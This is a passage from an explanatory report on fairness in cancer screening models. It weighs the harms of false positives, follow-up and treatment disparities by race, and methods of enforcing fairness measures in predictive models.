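The earlier start that Chapman and colleagues considered fairest would also expose Black women to more false positives. If 1,000 women have tomosynthesis every two years in their forties, about 460 will have at least one false-positive recall, and 84 will have at least one false-positive biopsy recommendation. In Chapman's simulation, starting at 40 instead of 50 prevented about 1.9 deaths per 1,000 Black women. The comparison is approximate because Ho and colleagues' false-positive figures are for women of all races. Many women would accept this exchange, but they can't judge it from the number of deaths prevented alone.

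The false positive rate in lung screening depends heavily on what radiologists count as abnormal. *The pros and cons of lung cancer screening* reports rates from 8% to 49% for first scans across studies. Even among studies that used Lung-RADS, a standard system for grading lung nodules, rates ranged from 10% to 25%. If Black and White patients mostly attend different hospitals, a difference in the hospitals' definitions of abnormal could look like a difference between races.

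### False alarms from AI mammogram readers

An AI system can distribute false alarms differently from a radiologist. Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, ran a commercial system on the tomosynthesis scans of 4,855 women at Duke University Medical Center. They chose women who remained free of breast cancer for two years, so every scan the system flagged was a false positive. About a quarter of the women were White, a quarter Black and a quarter Asian, and the rest were Hispanic.

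The system scored each scan for how likely it was to show cancer. The odds of a false positive were 1.5 times as high for Black women as for White women (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 1.8), and 0.7 times as high for Asian women. For example, if the system flagged 10% of White women, it would flag about 14% of Black women. The odds were 1.9 times as high for women aged 71 to 80 as for women in their fifties, and 0.6 times as high for women aged 41 to 50.

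A second score predicted cancer in the following year. False positives on that score were also more common among Black women, and the odds of a false positive were 2.8 times as high for women with extremely dense breasts as for women with fatty breasts.

Radiologists showed almost the reverse pattern. They recalled Asian women most often in Alsheik and colleagues' study and had fewer false alarms among older women in Ho and colleagues' study. The studies cover different hospitals, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a hospital that adopts an AI system could shift false alarms from one group to another even if the total stays the same.

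The cause of the Black–White difference is unclear. RSNA's *Age, Race Impact AI Performance on Digital Mammograms* (2024) includes the scan of a 59-year-old Black woman that the system flagged only because of calcium deposits in her blood vessels. Nguyen told RSNA that few diverse collections of mammograms are available for training such systems. The researchers did not measure sensitivity, as the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging points out. The system may have flagged more healthy Black women because it was more likely to flag Black women in general, in which case it may also have found more of their cancers.

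Other tests give mixed results. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers women with previous breast surgery or a clip marking an earlier biopsy site. Its counts imply that, among cancer-free women with only a clip, the AI tool gave a high score to 6.1% of scans from White women and 9.8% of scans from everyone else. Among those who had had surgery, the rates were 6.5% and 8.6%. These rates are not adjusted for age, and the women with false positives were older.

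*Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* tested a model on selected regions of mammograms and found that false positives were much more common in dense breasts. Race and age were no longer significant predictors once the researchers accounted for other differences between the patients and their images. This finding would help a developer identify the cause of a racial gap, but it would not prevent any biopsies.

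In the British breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025) used 306,839 past mammograms from three centres to simulate replacing the second radiologist with an AI system whenever the AI agreed with the first. The recall rate fell from 4.4% to 4.1%, and cancer detection hardly changed.

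With two radiologists, 19.6% of the White women recalled had cancer, compared with 17.5% of the non-White women. The AI raised both figures but left the gap about the same. The radiologists' results imply that non-White women had fewer false alarms per 1,000 screens (about 38, compared with 41 for White women) but more per cancer found (4.7, compared with 4.1), because cancer was less common among them.

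Oberije and colleagues conclude that the AI did not worsen existing differences, but several of them worked for the system's developer, and they had usable ethnicity data from only one centre, in London. They also combined all non-White women into one group, so if the AI flagged Black women more often and Asian women less often, as at Duke, the two differences could cancel out.

### More procedures for each false alarm

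Fewer false alarms do not always mean fewer procedures. In Ho and colleagues' data, about one in seven false-positive recalls on tomosynthesis led to a biopsy recommendation. Yearly tomosynthesis reduced the ten-year chance of a false-positive recall by 6.7 percentage points compared with ordinary mammograms, but the chance of a false-positive biopsy recommendation by only half a point. More imaging would probably have settled most of the false alarms it prevented. Someone comparing only false positive rates would conclude that tomosynthesis greatly reduced harm, although false-positive biopsy recommendations hardly changed.

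Evidence on biopsies by race is limited. Alsheik and colleagues report recalls and cancers by race but not biopsies. Patient Care Online's *A False-Positive Breast Cancer Screening Result Discourages Future Mammography* describes a study of 3.5 million mammograms in which false-positive biopsy recommendations were most common among Black women and women of other or multiple races. Nyante and colleagues found that, among women having further imaging after an abnormal mammogram, false positives were most common in Asian and Pacific Islander women.

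A biopsy recommendation does not always lead to a biopsy. AuntMinnie's *Older, Black women undergo lower biopsy rates after abnormal mammogram* reports on 318,977 recommendations. Researchers found a record of the biopsy in 74.8% of cases overall, but in only 71.5% for Black women and 52.5% for American Indian women. Some women without a record may have had the biopsy elsewhere.

The formula above counts fewer procedures per alarm as less harm, but that is true only if the women who miss a biopsy are healthy. Some of them have cancer, and nobody knows which ones without the biopsy. A low procedure rate may therefore reflect careful doctors, patients who cannot get care, or patients who refuse it. In *Independent Predictors Associated with Patient Refusal of Invasive Diagnostic Procedures*, 60 of 479 people declined an invasive test that specialists had recommended after a lung scan, including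 14% of those in the most suspicious category.

When a model such as PLCOm2012 selects people for lung scans, a false positive leads first to a scan, and most people need nothing more. Rendle, Saia and colleagues (2024), in *Rates of Downstream Procedures and Complications Associated With Lung Cancer Screening*, followed 9,266 people who had a first scan in five American health systems. The scan was abnormal for 1,472 (15.9%). Of these, 140 were diagnosed with lung cancer within a year, and the other 1,332 had false alarms.

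In the study, 31.9% of people had further imaging and 2.8% had an invasive procedure. Twice as many people had further imaging as had abnormal scans, so much of it must have followed scans that counted as normal. Some of that imaging may have been unrelated to screening, but the rest is a burden that the scan's false positive rate leaves out. About 260 people had an invasive procedure and only about 150 people in the study had cancer, so at least 100 people must have had a procedure without having cancer.

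The share of screened people who have invasive procedures varies between health systems. Among 82,641 veterans screened for lung cancer through the Veterans Health Administration, 2.1% had an invasive procedure within ten months (Núñez, Caverly and colleagues, 2022), compared with 4.2% in the National Lung Screening Trial. In Britain, Balata and colleagues found that only 0.6% of screened people without lung cancer had an invasive test other than surgery, and none had a major complication.

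In *Procedural complications associated with invasive diagnostic procedures after lung cancer screening*, Yang, Shih and colleagues cite that British result alongside their own from Florida, where 301 of 7,041 screened people (4.3%) had an invasive procedure within a year. They matched these people with others of the same age, sex and general health who had a scan but no procedure. Black people made up 14.0% of those who had a procedure and 18.6% of those who did not. The difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, the data did not show who had cancer, so Black patients may have avoided unnecessary procedures or missed ones they needed.

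### More complications for each procedure

Four American studies measured how often invasive procedures after lung screening cause complications. Two of them compared patients with similar people who had no procedure, to avoid counting illnesses that would have occurred anyway.

| Study | Patients | Had a procedure | Complications among those who did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rendle and colleagues | Five health systems | 2.8% | 30.6%, including 20.6% with a major one |
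| Núñez and colleagues | Veterans | 2.1% | 8.7% major, 11.7% intermediate |
| Zhao and colleagues | Privately insured | 3.5% | 16.6% more than in the comparison group |
| Yang, Shih and colleagues | Florida, including Medicaid | 4.3% | 16.6% more than in the comparison group |

The data on privately insured patients come from *Updated Analysis of Complication Rates Associated With Invasive Diagnostic Procedures* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2020), which used insurance claims for 18,887 people. The four rates are not directly comparable, partly because Núñez and colleagues counted complications within ten days of a procedure, while Zhao and colleagues counted them for three months. But all four teams found that complications were more common than in the National Lung Screening Trial. The trial's rate was 17.7% in Rendle and colleagues' comparison and 9.4% in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, which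 used a different measure.

These rates probably overstate the danger of a false positive, because they include patients who had cancer and were more likely to need major surgery. *The pros and cons of lung cancer screening* reports that false positives in the trial led to invasive procedures for 17 people in 1,000 and to significant complications for 0.4 in 1,000. That is about one person with a significant complication for every 40 who had a procedure.

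The type of procedure made the largest difference. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the additional complication rate was 9.2% after a needle biopsy or cell sample, 20.4% after bronchoscopy (passing a tube into the airways), and 38.5% after chest surgery. Among veterans, surgery multiplied the odds of a complication by 7.7, and several nonsurgical procedures by 1.5. Patients with dementia had 3.9 times the odds of other patients.

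Poverty may also matter. Major complications were more common in Florida than among Zhao and colleagues' privately insured patients (5.6% compared with 1.7%). Yang, Shih and colleagues suggest that this may be because their data included people on Medicaid, who tend to be in worse health. But they had no data on deprivation to test this, and both estimates are uncertain enough that the true rates could be similar.

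None of the four teams reports complication rates by race among its main results. Zhao and colleagues matched patients on age, sex, state and general health, but not race. Yang, Shih and colleagues recorded race, but only 42 of the people who had a procedure were Black. A study would need about 200 people who had a procedure in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the complication rate from 10% to 20%. The veterans' records may include enough people for a comparison, since 1,741 veterans had a procedure and the veterans screened were more racially diverse than the trial's participants.

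Nobody can say whether a false alarm in lung screening is more dangerous for Black patients than for White patients until researchers make that comparison. The fourfold gap between groups A and B is a hypothetical example of a difference that could exist even when false positive rates are equal.

### Bills and worry

In the United States, a false positive on a screening mammogram can leave a woman with a bill for follow-up tests. When Alsheik and colleagues were writing, federal law barred insurers from charging patients a share of the cost of the screening mammogram, but not of any diagnostic imaging or biopsy that followed. They cite an average cost to private insurers of $1,200 per recall.

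McGuinness and Crew (2018), in *The Challenges of Screening Mammography in Racial/Ethnic Minority Populations*, report that false-positive mammograms cost patients an average of $200 each in 2012 and 2013. That is four hours' pay for someone earning $50 an hour and twenty hours' pay for someone earning $10. Patients may also lose wages attending appointments. So even if two groups have the same false positive rate and the same bills, a false positive is a heavier burden for the poorer group. The $200 is a national average, so it does not show how much women of different races or incomes paid.

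False positives also cause distress. McGuinness and Crew cite studies in which some women with false positives were as distressed as women with breast cancer, and others in which the distress lasted up to a year. They found little research on false positives among minority patients.

### Patients who do not come back

A false positive can also discourage a woman from future screening. *False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography* (Miglioretti, 2024) summarizes the study of 3.5 million mammograms from more than a million American women between 2005 and 2017. After a correct all-clear, 77% of women had another screening mammogram within 30 months. The figure was 67% after a false positive that led to a biopsy recommendation, and 61% after one that led doctors to tell the woman to come back in six months to check for changes. Among women told to come back in six months after two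 mammograms in a row, it was 56%.

A recall for extra imaging alone reduced the return rate by only about two percentage points. Two groups with the same number of false alarms could therefore have quite different dropout rates if doctors resolve one group's alarms immediately and the other's after six months.

Asian and Hispanic women were the most likely not to return for screening after a false positive. According to Patient Care Online, their return rates fell by 20 to 25 percentage points after a false positive with a six-month follow-up, compared with about 16 points for women overall. After a false-positive biopsy recommendation, their return rates fell by 13 to 14 points, compared with 10 overall. The researchers did not investigate the reasons.

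So for every 1,000 Asian women with a false positive and a six-month follow-up, at least 200 miss a mammogram they would otherwise have had. At the detection rate in Alsheik and colleagues' study, those mammograms would have found about one cancer. The true number may be higher because, as Miglioretti notes, women who have had a false positive are more likely than others to develop breast cancer later.

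False alarms that discourage women from returning for screening can also make a comparison of sensitivity misleading. Researchers usually calculate a mammogram's sensitivity only among women who attend. If a woman stops attending after a false alarm and develops cancer three years later, her cancer does not count as a miss. Sensitivity could be the same for Asian and White women even if false alarms had stopped many more Asian women from attending.

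In an older survey that McGuinness and Crew cite, 93% of White women, 80% of Black women and 71% of Hispanic women said they were likely to continue screening after a false positive. Women may not do what they say they will, but both sources suggest that a false positive discourages Hispanic women more than most.

### A higher threshold or better follow-up care

If a false positive does more harm in one group, that could justify a higher threshold for that group. The best threshold depends on the harm of each false positive compared with the benefit of each detected case. A larger number of false positives does not justify a higher threshold by itself, because it does not make each one more harmful. More procedures per false positive, or more complications per procedure, can justify a higher threshold. Long, who generally defends a single threshold, accepts this exception.

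If false alarms are more harmful in one group, the best threshold for that group could be much higher. Suppose a threshold of 5% is right for group A, which means the benefit of detecting one case equals the harm of 19 false alarms. Suppose also that complications account for half of the harm of a false alarm in A. If complications are four times as common in group B and the rest of the harm is the same, a false alarm is 2.5 times as harmful there (0.5 + 4 × 0.5). The benefit of detecting one case then equals the harm of only 7.6 false alarms, so the best threshold for B would be 1/(1 + 7.6), or about 11.6%.

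People in B with a risk between 5% and 11.6% would then lose their scans, and the programme would miss the cancers among them. On the assumed values, they would be better off without a scan from this programme, but only because its follow-up care is so poor. If the programme instead gave B the same follow-up care as A, it would prevent 150 of the 200 complications without missing any more cancers. To prevent 150 complications by reducing false positives alone, it would have to cut B's false positive rate from 10% to 2.5%, which would normally lower sensitivity.

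Follow-up care can be improved. Britain's low rate of invasive tests suggests that American hospitals could do fewer, and Yang, Shih and colleagues suspect that American hospitals follow the guidelines on lung nodules less closely. According to an analysis cited in *The pros and cons of lung cancer screening*, using Lung-RADS in the trial would have prevented about a quarter of the invasive procedures that followed false positives. For breast screening, hospitals could offer Black women tomosynthesis as often as White women. Patient Care Online mentions evidence that reading a mammogram and doing any extra imaging on the same day could reduce anxiety and save women a second visit. Insurers could stop charging for follow-up tests.

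Some of the harm will remain even with excellent care, because a biopsy is more dangerous for some patients than for others. But the risk factors that Núñez and colleagues identified, such as dementia, are characteristics of individual patients. If a programme raised the threshold for a whole racial group, healthy people in that group would lose scans because of other people's illnesses. A doctor can take each patient's frailty into account before the scan and again before a biopsy. Núñez and colleagues think doctors treating veterans may already be doing this, which would explain why those doctors carried out fewer procedures than doctors in the trial.

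Patients' values also differ within groups. In the survey that McGuinness and Crew cite, 76% of White women, 59% of Hispanic women and 53% of Black women would accept a recall for more imaging if it meant that screening found more cancers. It would be better to ask each woman what she prefers than to set a higher threshold for Black women, because a higher threshold would overrule the 53% who would accept the recall.

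A hospital may have to choose a threshold before it can improve its follow-up care. If its own records show that false positives do much more harm in one group, a higher threshold for that group could protect it in the meantime. The published complication rates for lung screening do not justify setting a higher threshold for any racial group.

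## Does a detected case bring the same benefit in every group?

A true positive is a person with the disease whom the model has flagged. That person's health improves only if follow-up tests confirm the diagnosis in time and treatment then works. Two groups can therefore gain very different amounts from screening even if the model is equally sensitive in both.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people with cancer, and screening has a sensitivity of 90% in both. In A, 90% of the people whose cancer is flagged complete their follow-up tests, and 95% of those receive treatment. In B, the shares are 70% and 85%.

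| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with cancer | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Complete follow-up | 81 | 63 |
| Receive treatment | 77 | 54 |

The last row comes from multiplying three shares:

share treated through screening = sensitivity × share completing follow-up × share of those who receive treatment

Screening leads to treatment for 77% of the cancers in A and 54% in B, even though sensitivity is the same in both groups. A better model could not close this gap, because even if it flagged every cancer in B, only about 60 of the 100 people with cancer there would receive treatment (70% × 85%).

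### From a positive lung scan to treatment

Many Americans with a suspicious lung scan do not get the follow-up that guidelines recommend. I.M. Matters' *Diagnostic follow-up after positive lung cancer screening often falls short* (2025) describes a study by Pinsky and colleagues of 64,555 Medicare patients who had their first positive scan between 2015 and 2021. Of these patients, 59.7% had the recommended follow-up, 32.3% had less and 7.9% had more.

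Patients with more suspicious scans were more likely to receive the recommended follow-up. HealthDay (2025) reports that 49.2% of patients with a Lung-RADS score of 3, the least suspicious positive result, received it, compared with 79.5% of those with a score of 4X, the most suspicious. Patients who had cancer were therefore probably more likely to receive the recommended follow-up than the overall figure suggests.

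At score 3, the odds of having too little follow-up were 1.26 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, 1.56 times as high for Hispanic patients and 1.66 times as high for Asian patients. If 38% of White patients had too little follow-up, about 44% of Black patients and about half of Hispanic and Asian patients would too. Hispanic patients were also more likely than White patients to have more follow-up than recommended, so their care seems to have been less consistent.

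It is unclear how much harm this does. Patients with less follow-up had a lower rate of lung cancer over the next two years, so their doctors may have rightly judged some of them to be at low risk. But people who have fewer tests are less likely to be diagnosed, and some of their cancers may not have been found yet. Pinsky and colleagues concluded that the main problem was too little follow-up, not too much.

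Other studies differ on whether race predicts follow-up. AuntMinnie's *Almost a third of veterans don't get lung cancer screening follow-up* reports that 28.8% of 28,294 veterans had late follow-up or none. The odds of this were 1.19 times as high for Black veterans, even though all the veterans belonged to one integrated health system. *Lung-Reporting and Data System Category (Lung-RADS) and Adherence to Low-Dose Computed Tomography* found that only 28.5% of 4,518 people with a positive scan had the recommended follow-up, but race was not an independent predictor.

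Among people in that study whose first scan was negative, however, only 21.7% had another scan within 11 to 15 months, and Black people had 13% lower odds of having one than White people. The trials in which CT screening reduced deaths offered several rounds of scans, so a group in which more people stop after one round will probably benefit less, no matter how sensitive the scan is.

After diagnosis, groups can also differ in how often they receive curative treatment. Lynch, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Lung Cancer Treatment Disparities by Race Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, studied 28,287 patients with early-stage non-small cell lung cancer, the most common type of lung cancer. In 2017–2019, 72.2% of Black patients and 84.9% of White patients had surgery or radiotherapy that could cure them. After they adjusted for age, other illnesses, frailty, previous use of health care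 and other measured differences, the figures were 78.4% and 86.8%. These differences therefore explained about a third of the gap.

The rest of the gap was in surgery. After the same adjustments, 43.7% of Black patients and 53.1% of White patients had surgery. Radiotherapy rates were equal, at 32.6%. Some of the difference in surgery arises after a doctor has recommended it. *Equity and Opportunities in Lung Cancer Care* cites a study in which 69% of Black patients and 83% of White patients with such a recommendation had the operation. It lists poor insurance, distrust of doctors and a lack of experienced surgeons nearby among the possible reasons.

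The causes of undertreatment may differ between groups. In Los Angeles County, 18.0% of Black patients, 15.8% of Hispanic patients and 10.8% of White patients with early-stage lung cancer did not get the treatment that guidelines recommend (Gorbatov, Arizpe and colleagues, 2026, *Racial and ethnic disparities in receipt of guideline-concordant treatment*). After adjustment for neighbourhood socioeconomic status, the gap between Hispanic and White patients was no longer significant, but Black patients still had 1.55 times the odds of White patients of not getting the recommended treatment. The registry had no information on other illnesses, which might explain part of the remaining gap.

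Broad racial categories can also hide differences between subgroups. *Racial/ethnic disparities in curative-intent treatment for early-stage non-small cell lung cancer patients* found that in Florida, the odds of receiving treatment meant to cure were 43% lower for Hispanic Black patients than for White patients. The odds were only 24% lower for West Indian Black patients, and that difference from White patients could be due to chance.

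These treatment studies include cancers that doctors found because of symptoms or by accident, so their treatment rates may not apply to screening. People who attend screening may be healthier and have better access to care, and 90% of the SUMMIT participants with cancer had treatment that could cure them. If Lynch and colleagues' adjusted rates did apply to screening, a programme with 80% sensitivity for White people would need about 89% sensitivity for Black people for the same share of cancers to be treated in both groups.

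### From an abnormal mammogram to a diagnosis

Delay can also reduce the benefit of finding a cancer. The best-known figures on Latina women, now mainly of historical interest, come from work done in 2006 and 2007. Ramirez, Pérez-Stable and colleagues (2013), in *Time to definitive diagnosis of breast cancer*, reviewed the records of 186 Latina and 74 White women with abnormal mammograms at clinics in six American cities. Half of the White women had a definite answer within 27 days, and half of the Latina women had one within 60 days.

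The slowest cases were more worrying than the medians. 80% of White women had an answer within 71 days, but it took 226 days for 80% of Latina women to get one. Karliner, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) cite evidence in *Mammography facilities serving vulnerable women have longer follow-up times* that a delay of more than three months before treatment can allow a breast cancer to advance.

A study by Karliner and colleagues suggests that how soon a woman gets a biopsy depends heavily on where she has her mammogram. They examined 17,750 mammograms that called for a biopsy at eight facilities in the San Francisco area between 2005 and 2011. At the four faster facilities, 82% of the mammograms led to a biopsy within 30 days, and race made no difference. At the four slower ones, the figure was 62% overall, with 64% for White women and 53% for Black women.

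Three of the slower facilities, but none of the faster ones, served large numbers of minority women, women with little education or women with limited English. The slower facilities had fewer radiologists, and their wait for a biopsy appointment averaged 7.5 days, compared with 1.8 at the faster ones. All the faster facilities contacted women directly about a suspicious result, in addition to sending the legally required letter, but only half of the slower ones did.

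Among women with cancer, 20% at the slower facilities had stage IIB or worse, compared with 14% at the faster ones. The delays probably don't explain the whole difference. By four months, the share of mammograms with a biopsy was nearly the same at both kinds of facility (85% and 89%), and some women at the slower facilities may already have had more advanced cancer when they arrived.

A smaller and more recent gap shows how a hospital's organization can affect one group more than others. In *Time to diagnostic resolution after an uncertain screening mammogram*, Kumar, Banco and colleagues (2020) found that Chinese patients in Boston waited a median of 34 days, compared with 24 for everyone else. Chinese patients got an answer faster if their primary care doctor worked at the same hospital, but this made no clear difference for other patients. Ten more days of waiting prolongs patients' worry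 but is unlikely to change the outcome of a cancer.

### Colonoscopy after a positive stool test

Follow-up is even more important in bowel screening, because a stool test can only suggest that something is wrong. A colonoscopy is needed to find the cancer or to remove adenomas, which are growths that might turn into cancer.

Alagoz, May and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of racial disparities in follow-up and quality of colonoscopy*, simulated screening with a test that is equally sensitive in both groups but followed up at different rates. They assumed that 46.7% of White adults and 39.7% of Black adults have a colonoscopy after a positive result on the common test for hidden blood in stool. The test detects 74% of cancers. If people with cancer follow up at these same rates, one round of testing leads to a colonoscopy for about 35% of White adults with cancer and 29% of Black adults with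 cancer.

They also assumed that the doctors who perform screening colonoscopies on Black adults find adenomas in 26% of patients instead of 29%. The table shows lifetime deaths from colorectal cancer in the simulation.

| Scenario | Deaths per 1,000 adults |
| --- | --- |
| Black adults, no screening | 34.4 |
| Black adults, screening as it is now | 9.3 |
| Black adults, with White adults' follow-up rates | 8.4 |
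| Black adults, with White adults' colonoscopy quality | 8.4 |
| Black adults, with both | 7.6 |
| White adults, screening as it is now | 6.4 |

Equal follow-up and equal colonoscopy quality would together remove 59% of the gap in deaths. This estimate depends on assumptions such as the difference in follow-up, which the team set at 15%, although the studies it reviewed reported anywhere from 3% to 20%. Several members of the team work for Exact Sciences, which makes a stool DNA test.

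*Real-World Adherence and Follow-Up Colonoscopy After Multitarget Stool DNA Screening* found that White patients in one regional health system had the lowest rate of follow-up colonoscopy of any racial group, at 67.3%. The rate was also lower among patients with household incomes below $50,000 (61.8%) than among those in the next income band (73.5%).

Differences between organizations can be much larger than the average gap between races. Across 38 American health care organizations, the share of patients who had a colonoscopy within 180 days of an abnormal stool test ranged from 13.1% to 69.9%, according to *Development of a Follow-Up Measure to Ensure Complete Screening for Colorectal Cancer*. A hospital therefore needs to measure its own follow-up rates rather than assume that national averages apply.

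A screening program also needs to know where it loses patients. *Barriers to Timely Colonoscopy Completion Following Abnormal Fecal Immunochemical Test Results* traced 728 patients in a health system that serves many people who are poor or uninsured. Doctors referred 65% of them to a specialist, the clinic scheduled a colonoscopy for 66% of those referred, and 84% of those with an appointment had the procedure within six months. Only 36% of the original group had a colonoscopy in that time. Most of the losses happened before patients had an appointment, so appointment reminders would help much less than fixing referrals and scheduling.

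### Differences that equal care would not remove

In the colorectal simulation, 41% of the gap in deaths remained when follow-up and colonoscopy quality were equal. The simulation used lower survival rates for Black patients at the same stage of cancer. Those rates partly reflect the treatment patients received, so the remaining gap can't all be attributed to biology.

Some differences come from the tumours themselves. Black women have a higher risk of triple-negative breast cancer (Wilkerson, Gentle and colleagues, 2024, *Disparities in Breast Cancer Care*). These tumours lack the three receptors that several of the main breast cancer drugs target, and they tend to grow quickly. It is hard to say in general whether these traits make detection more or less valuable. A fast-growing tumour is more likely to appear between mammograms, but catching it a year earlier may matter more than it would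 for a slow-growing one.

Other illnesses also limit the benefit of detection. In Lynch and colleagues' study, 37.7% of Black patients and 28.6% of White patients had at least three other conditions, and 12.3% of Black patients and 7.2% of White patients were moderately or severely frail. A surgeon may reasonably decide not to operate on a frail patient, and even successful treatment adds little to the life of someone who will soon die of heart disease.

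### Ranking people by the years of life they would gain

Some researchers would account for this by selecting people based on how much life they can expect to gain from screening instead of their risk of cancer, as with the LYFS-CT model. Suppose two smokers each have a 2% risk of dying of lung cancer, and screening would prevent a fifth of such deaths, so each has a 0.4% chance that screening will save their life. If it does, the first can expect to live another 12 years and the second another 10. Their average gains are about 17.5 and 14.6 days. With the threshold of 16.2 days that Young and colleagues examined, only the first qualifies.

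This result is sensible if the second person is severely ill. A model that predicts only cancer risk might give a very frail 79-year-old high priority for a scan, although that person has little to gain from it and could die from surgery.

Giving people lower priority for screening because of a shorter life expectancy is more troubling when poverty or poor access to care has shortened their lives. Coots and colleagues describe the concern that a life-years model may predict social disadvantage instead of the benefit of screening. Black Americans have a lower average life expectancy than White Americans, partly because of income and where they live, so such a model could give them lower priority for a scan because of earlier injustice.

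Coots and colleagues classify this as label bias, but it differs from the use of medical costs to measure need, which understated how ill Black patients were. If the estimate of a shorter life expectancy is accurate, preventing a death does add fewer years. The moral objection is that a programme should not treat saving someone's life as less valuable because society has already shortened it. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off would say that a shorter life is a reason to offer more help.

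The concern also depends on the cancer risk the model predicts. In Young and colleagues' national estimates, Black smokers were the most likely to qualify for screening, so their higher cancer risk outweighed their shorter life expectancy. They might still rank lower than they would on a model that counted deaths prevented. Removing race from LYFS-CT made fewer Black people eligible, so it is not an easy remedy.

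A programme could instead use life expectancy only to exclude people who are too ill to benefit, and then rank everyone else by the chance that screening will prevent their death. The estimate of life expectancy should rely on a person's own illnesses as far as possible. Otherwise a healthy 60-year-old could lose priority because other people in the same group have heart disease.

### What trials of risk-based screening can show about groups

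A trial can measure the whole sequence from risk score to outcome, but only if it has enough people in each group. WISDOM, the American trial of risk-based breast screening, is too small for most comparisons between groups. *WISDOM randomized trial comparing risk-based versus annual breast cancer screening* (Fiscalini, Blum and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77% of the women in the randomized part were White and 6% were Black. About 77% had a college degree, and 53% lived in the least deprived areas.

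The randomized part included 1,618 Black women. At the trial's overall rate, they would have had about 30 cancers, only a few of them at stage IIB or worse. The real number may be lower, because Black women made up 1.7% of participants in 2016–2019 and 11.5% in 2022, so many joined late and had less time to develop cancer. *Integrating breast cancer polygenic risk scores at scale in the WISDOM Study* lists outcomes including advanced cancers, biopsies, anxiety and adherence, but no comparison by race or income.

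The risk-based schedule may not work equally well for everyone. The trial's risk estimates used polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants. Wilkerson and colleagues report that these scores predict breast cancer less well in people of non-European ancestry, particularly African ancestry. If the schedule gave some Black women too little screening, the trial's average result might not show it, because most participants were White.

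Esserman, who led the trial, said its findings "should transform clinical guidelines" (UCSF, 2025). A commentary quoted by Springer Medicine is more cautious because many participants did not follow their screening schedule. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), women assigned to yearly screening had 46,919 mammograms per 100,000 person-years, less than half of the roughly 100,000 expected with perfect attendance. If attendance also differed by race or income, the trial's average would be a poor guide to each group's benefit.

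The European trial MyPeBS may add evidence. It recruited 53,143 women in Belgium, France, Israel, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, and *Unanswered questions* describes it as ongoing. Like WISDOM, it tests whether risk-based screening is no worse than standard screening at preventing more advanced cancers. A finding that it is no worse overall would not show whether the same is true for women in each ethnic or income group.

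### Whether the model or the health system is responsible

A developer could fairly object that the model caused none of these losses. It flagged 90 of the 100 cancers in group B, and the hospital failed to follow up or treat 36 of them. Changing the model would do little good. Raising its sensitivity in B from 90% to 95% would lead to treatment for about three more people, while raising B's follow-up rate to A's 90% would lead to treatment for about 15 more. In Karliner and colleagues' study, Black and White women had biopsies equally quickly at the faster facilities, which suggests that better care can remove a gap without any change to the model.

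But a hospital's choice of model or test also affects what its staff and patients do after a positive result. In Alagoz and colleagues' figures, 60.5% of Black adults have a colonoscopy after a positive stool DNA test, compared with 39.7% after a positive test for hidden blood. The DNA test also detects 94% of cancers, and the hidden-blood test 74%. One round of DNA testing would therefore lead to a colonoscopy for about 57% of Black adults with cancer, compared with 29% for the hidden-blood test.

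That does not prove the DNA test is better. People take it every three years instead of every year, it produces about six times as many false positives, and the patients who use it may be more likely to follow up regardless of the test. Still, the hospital could not choose sensibly between the tests from their sensitivities alone.

Both arguments are right, but about different decisions. A hospital should judge a screening programme by what patients eventually receive, so it should track follow-up and treatment by group as well as sensitivity. Subgroup net benefit can account for missed follow-up and treatment if λ, which represents how well treatment works, is set lower for a group that often goes untreated. To use the same λ for everyone is to assume that a detected case brings the same benefit in every group.

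The developer's objection is stronger when it comes to the remedy. A flagged cancer in group B is only about 70% as likely to lead to treatment as one in group A, so if the best threshold for A is 5%, the best one for B would be about 7%. As in the case where false alarms are more harmful in one group, a higher threshold would deny people scans because their care is poor, including people who would have completed every step toward treatment.

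Improving follow-up avoids this, though evidence on how to do it is still limited. *Centralized Colorectal Cancer Screening Outreach in Federally Qualified Health Centers* reports a trial at American community health centres in which 33 of 48 patients (68.8%) in the outreach group had a colonoscopy within six months of an abnormal stool test, compared with 8 of 18 (44.4%) who had usual care. With so few patients, the difference could be due to chance.

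## What happens when a model is changed to satisfy a fairness measure?

A developer who finds a gap in sensitivity between groups usually can't improve a hospital's follow-up care, but can change the model until the gap closes, which may or may not help patients. A model can reach equal sensitivity by detecting more disease in one group or less in the other, and some of the extra detections may not be worth the additional false alarms.

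### Three ways to enforce a measure

One method changes how the model learns. In ordinary training, a computer adjusts the model until its predictions are as close as possible to the recorded outcomes. A developer can add a penalty for unfairness, so that the computer minimizes:

prediction error + w × difference between groups

The developer chooses which difference to penalize, such as the gap in sensitivity, and how much weight (w) to give it. Setting w to zero gives ordinary training. As w rises, training puts more emphasis on shrinking the gap, even if predictions get worse.

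Another method, proposed by Hardt and colleagues, keeps the scores unchanged and sets a separate threshold for each group. A training penalty can have the same effect less visibly, by raising or lowering one group's scores.

Developers can also add race to the model's inputs or remove it. Neither change targets a particular fairness measure, so developers have to test the new model to see how its error rates changed. In Khor and colleagues' colorectal models, for example, adding race improved calibration for Black patients but widened the gap in false positive rates. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) also mentions methods that alter the training data.

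### Levelling down

The accurate lung cancer model described earlier had a sensitivity of 80% in group A and 50% in group B, because more of B's cancers occurred in people at low risk. A programme could close that gap by raising sensitivity in B or lowering it in A. The table shows the net benefit per 10,000 people at the programme's 2% threshold.

| | Sensitivity in A | Sensitivity in B | Net benefit in A | Net benefit in B |
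| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same threshold for everyone | 80% | 50% | 102 | 41 |
| Scan more people in B | 80% | 80% | 102 | −8 |
| Scan fewer people in A | 50% | 50% | 64 | 41 |

The last row is a case of levelling down. To get this result, the programme would turn away 1,875 people in A who have a 4% risk, 75 of whom would have cancer, without benefiting anyone in B.

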